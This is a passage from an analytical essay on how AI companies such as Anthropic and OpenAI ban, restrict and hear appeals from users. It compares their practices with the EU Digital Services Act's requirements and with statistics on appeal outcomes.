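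Anthropic had disclosed that the restriction existed, but it did not tell users when it was active, although its restrictions on hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model were visible. The company argued that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and that the restriction avoided helping those most willing to break those terms. After protests, it told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said it would make the restriction visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

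There is a case for hiding such a restriction. Someone who is copying a model can learn from a visible refusal which requests to rephrase and which account to replace. If the restriction is hidden, they may waste time and money on poor answers.

The harm to people whom the classifier misjudges is much greater, though. An engineer doing legitimate work may spend days looking for a fault in their own code. They cannot appeal or try another service, because they do not know they have been penalized. The provider also misses their complaints, which are one of the ways it finds out about its mistakes. Once users know that a company secretly weakens some answers, they may suspect a penalty whenever the model performs badly.

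The objection stands even though Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect only a tiny share of traffic, because that estimate does not measure how often the safeguard would be right. A visible restriction on 0.03% of requests would have been a small nuisance by comparison.

### Reasons for a ban

Under its general policy, OpenAI "may notify" a user of the details and reasons when it takes action (*Transparency & content moderation*, 2026). This is much weaker than a promise to notify users unless a stated exception applies.

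In recent complaints about Claude, users had to guess why they were banned. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that people lost their accounts after confirming their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic said it uses identity checks for security and compliance, but it had not publicly addressed these complaints or confirmed that nationality was the cause.

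The subscriber in New Zealand cannot write a sensible appeal without knowing the reason for the ban. If Anthropic took a Russian passport as evidence of living in Russia, a recent electricity bill might correct the mistake. If it bans Russian citizens wherever they live, no proof of address will help. If it suspected fraud, the passport may have had nothing to do with the ban.

Companies can reply that detailed reasons help people evade the rules. That can justify keeping the details of detection secret, as with OpenAI's warnings. The argument is weak when a company bans somebody because of where they live, since that rule is already public.

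If even naming the rule and the conversation would reveal too much, for example because the company is still investigating a network, the company could show its evidence to an independent reviewer instead of the user. The reviewer could check whether the ban was justified without passing on the details. An innocent user would still find it harder to offer an explanation, so a company should keep such cases to a minimum and tell the user more once the investigation ends.

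### Penalties that reach the wrong people

Whether a penalty is proportionate depends on who it affects as well as how severe it is. Anthropic can put a whole organisation "on hold" because of unusual activity. Its help page addresses members whose own accounts are in good standing, so the company accepts that the hold affects people it has no complaint against. When these members log in, they see which organisation is on hold and can ask for a review.

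This is better than an unexplained error message. But an employee who has done nothing unusual may not know which colleague or program caused the problem, and so may have nothing useful to tell reviewers. The organisation's administrators are more likely to know, so they need a fuller explanation than other users. A short hold on everyone can be justified while a thief may be using the organisation's credentials. Once Anthropic has found the account responsible, it should restore access for the others.

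Individual blocks avoid this problem, but OpenAI tells developers that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", the code that stands for one end user of an app. Suppose a toxicology student loses access through a university's study app and then proves that the questions came from a set exercise. Even if OpenAI agrees that it made a mistake, it cannot restore the old identifier. The university could give the student a new one, but OpenAI asks developers to prevent blocked users from getting new identifiers.

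An irreversible penalty is hard to defend as a deliberate policy, and the word "currently" suggests that this one is a technical limitation. Until it fixes this, OpenAI could at least have a person review each permanent block within a few days and provide an approved way to issue a replacement identifier after a mistaken block.

### Who reviews the cases

In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that an automated system counted each account's violations and sent warnings that the account might be closed, while trained staff typically made the decisions about the individual violations behind a closure. A person also reviewed any appeal. This is close to the approach that the arithmetic of false flags supports, because the human check comes before the strikes add up. However, the description is two years old and OpenAI has since added many safeguards, so it may not apply to all of today's penalties.

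Anthropic's figures do not show how many of its bans a person reviewed. It banned 11.4 million accounts in six months, or about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes reviewing each one would take 950,000 hours, or more than a thousand people working full-time for those six months. A company might well consider this wasteful when many of the accounts are obvious copies of one another.

Reviewing appeals takes much less time. At 15 minutes each, the 398,000 appeals would have taken about 100,000 hours, the work of roughly 110 full-time reviewers. A company of Anthropic's size therefore has no good practical reason to leave appeals against permanent bans to software alone, though software could first pick out the ones that are easiest to grant.

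Some parts of Anthropic's process are better than a right of appeal alone. Users can dispute a warning by email before it contributes to a ban. Banned users can usually export their data, so a wrongly banned novelist need not lose a year's drafts, although Anthropic may restrict exports depending on the violation. But Anthropic says replies are taking longer than normal. The harm to someone who needs Claude for work grows every day, and an appeal that succeeds after two months may come too late to save a contract.

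OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through its support service, and says it may reassess a decision if it receives new information. It also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for instance by submitting obviously unfounded complaints. Some limit is necessary, because fraudsters can use a chatbot to write thousands of plausible appeals. But a security researcher who is repeatedly flagged by mistake may have to complain repeatedly. A company should judge such complaints by whether they are reasonable, regardless of how many there are.

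### What the Digital Services Act requires

AI companies have mostly written these procedures themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets legal requirements for many online services in the European Union, and four of its articles directly concern suspensions and bans.

Article 17 requires a service to give users reasons when it removes or restricts their content, or suspends or closes their account, for something illegal or against its terms. The explanation must include the facts behind the decision, the rule or law at issue, any use of automated tools, how long the penalty lasts and how to challenge it. It must be as precise as reasonably possible, which leaves room to protect detection methods. The requirement does not cover deceptive commercial content in high volumes, so a service does not have to give reasons to every spam account.

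Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the service free of charge. The service must reverse an unjustified decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the service may not leave them entirely to software.

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Users pay nothing or a small fee, and the service normally pays the body's charges if the user wins. The service must take part in good faith but does not have to follow the body's decisions.

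**Article 23** is a legal form of graduated sanction. A service must suspend users who *frequently* provide *manifestly* illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable time. Before it decides, it has to consider:

- how many manifestly illegal items the user provided in a given period;
- what share of the user's total content they made up;
- how serious the misuse was, including its consequences;
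- the user's intention, if the service can identify it.

The second factor accounts for heavy users, whose violations add up simply because they use the service so much. Ten illegal items out of 20 are much stronger evidence of misuse than ten out of 20,000. The service must also describe its policy clearly in its terms, with examples of what it takes into account and how long suspensions last. The vague references to "repeated violations" in AI companies' rules would probably not meet this requirement wherever Article 23 applied.

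Article 23 also requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend for a reasonable time the processing of complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts about 1.65 million such suspensions by very large services in the second half of 2025, almost all of them on YouTube. The same services imposed half as many suspensions, about 827,000, for manifestly illegal content.

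The duty to warn first covers manifestly illegal content, but most penalties rest on a company's own rules. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms. Article 14 still requires them to enforce those terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, but this is unlikely to require a chatbot provider to warn someone planning a bombing before suspending their account.

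### Which AI services the Act covers

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. Articles 20, 21 and 23 apply only to online platforms, which also spread that information to the public at the users' request. Social networks do this, but a private conversation with a chatbot is not spread to the public.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT in another category, very large online search engines. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, far above the threshold of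 45 million.

ChatGPT's new status as a search engine does little for someone who has lost an account, because the rights in Articles 20, 21 and 23 apply to users of platforms, not search engines. The status may not even cover ordinary conversations. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the candidates in a local election, which the Act should now cover, and then discusses whom to vote for, which it may not. Treating ChatGPT as a platform would have brought moderation duties, but it might also have helped OpenAI argue that it was not liable for the model's answers because they were other people's content.

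Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the decision somewhat more broadly. They note that it does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, and argue that OpenAI may have to include the chat function when it assesses risks. They also say it is not yet clear whether the Commission will ever designate that function separately. Even on their reading, a risk assessment of the whole service would not give a banned user a way to appeal.

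Lorente and Gardhouse go further in *Between search and platform*, arguing that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users type and the custom versions of ChatGPT (GPTs) that they build. On their view, ChatGPT is partly a search engine and partly a platform. If courts agreed, OpenAI would have to give reasons under Article 17 to users it banned for what they typed. The other three articles would still apply only if the service spread the content to the public.

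The position at the end of 2026 seems to be roughly this:

| Feature | Reasons (Article 17) | Appeals and rules on suspension (Articles 20, 21 and 23) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTs that users publish, posts on OpenAI's developer forum | Probably | Probably |
| ChatGPT search | Disputed | Probably not |
| Private ChatGPT conversations | Disputed | Probably not |
| Claude.ai | For some features | Depends on whether the feature makes users' content public |

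OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search feature, published GPTs, the forum and the video generator Sora. In it, OpenAI says users may challenge "certain" decisions under Article 20. This doesn't mean OpenAI accepts that every banned ChatGPT user has this right, because the duty to publish a report applies to more services than the duty to hear appeals. Anthropic is similarly cautious. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the Act, and the overview does not list them.

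A French user who loses their ChatGPT account because of a GPT they published has a good claim to an explanation, an internal appeal and a hearing by an outside body. Someone who loses their account because of a private question about explosives may have a claim to an explanation at most. Both users lose the same service, so it makes little sense for their rights to depend on where the alleged violation took place.

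### How often outside bodies disagree

Platforms reverse many of their own decisions when users complain. The Commission says they did so in 30% of 165 million internal appeals in the first two years. Maynard puts the reversal rate for very large services at 39.1% in the second half of 2025, ranging from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* gives a rate of 42% for the social network Tumblr. Anthropic's rate of 10.6% is lower than most of these but close to YouTube's. The platform figures also include appeals over single posts and products, so they do not establish that Anthropic rejects too many appeals.

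Outside bodies side with users more often. According to the Commission, they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Maynard finds that 85.5% of their decisions in the second half of the year went against the platform. The second figure appears to show that platforms get nearly every decision wrong.

The *Transparency Report* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, covers more than 10,200 decisions about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other social platforms between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre saw the disputed content in just over 2,900 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. In almost 7,400 others, the platform did not provide the content, so the user won by default. Overall, users won about 88% of the time, close to the 85.5% in Maynard's figures, which probably also include many decisions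 in which nobody had examined whether the platform was right.

| Who decided | Period | What users disputed | Share decided for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | Bans | 3.3% |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | Bans | 10.6% |
| Very large services | July–December 2025 | All kinds of decision | 39.1% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | April 2025–March 2026 | All kinds of decision | 59% |
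| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | To March 2026 | Account suspensions | 35% |

For AI companies, the 35% is the most relevant figure from an outside body. It suggests that independent reviewers can find many bad suspensions even after a platform has defended its decision. But it rests on fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 cases the centre was entitled to hear, and the centre could examine a case only if the platform provided the content. Platforms may have provided it more readily in cases they expected to win. People who dispute a suspension are also more likely to have a good argument than people who accept it, so the figure, like Anthropic's, is not an error rate.

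Users who win by default may gain nothing, since the platform can ignore the decision and the centre does not always find out whether the platform complied. The process takes 65 days on average, so it is too slow to help someone suspended for seven days, though it may still help someone banned permanently.

The centre does not hear disputes about chatbots. If a similar body did, it would have the same difficulty getting evidence, because a ban may rest on months of private conversations instead of a single post. The company might refuse to hand these over on privacy grounds. The user could solve this by agreeing to share them or by sending the body an exported copy of the account. The company would still have to identify the conversations it relied on, and the body would need a way to confirm that the user had not edited the copy.
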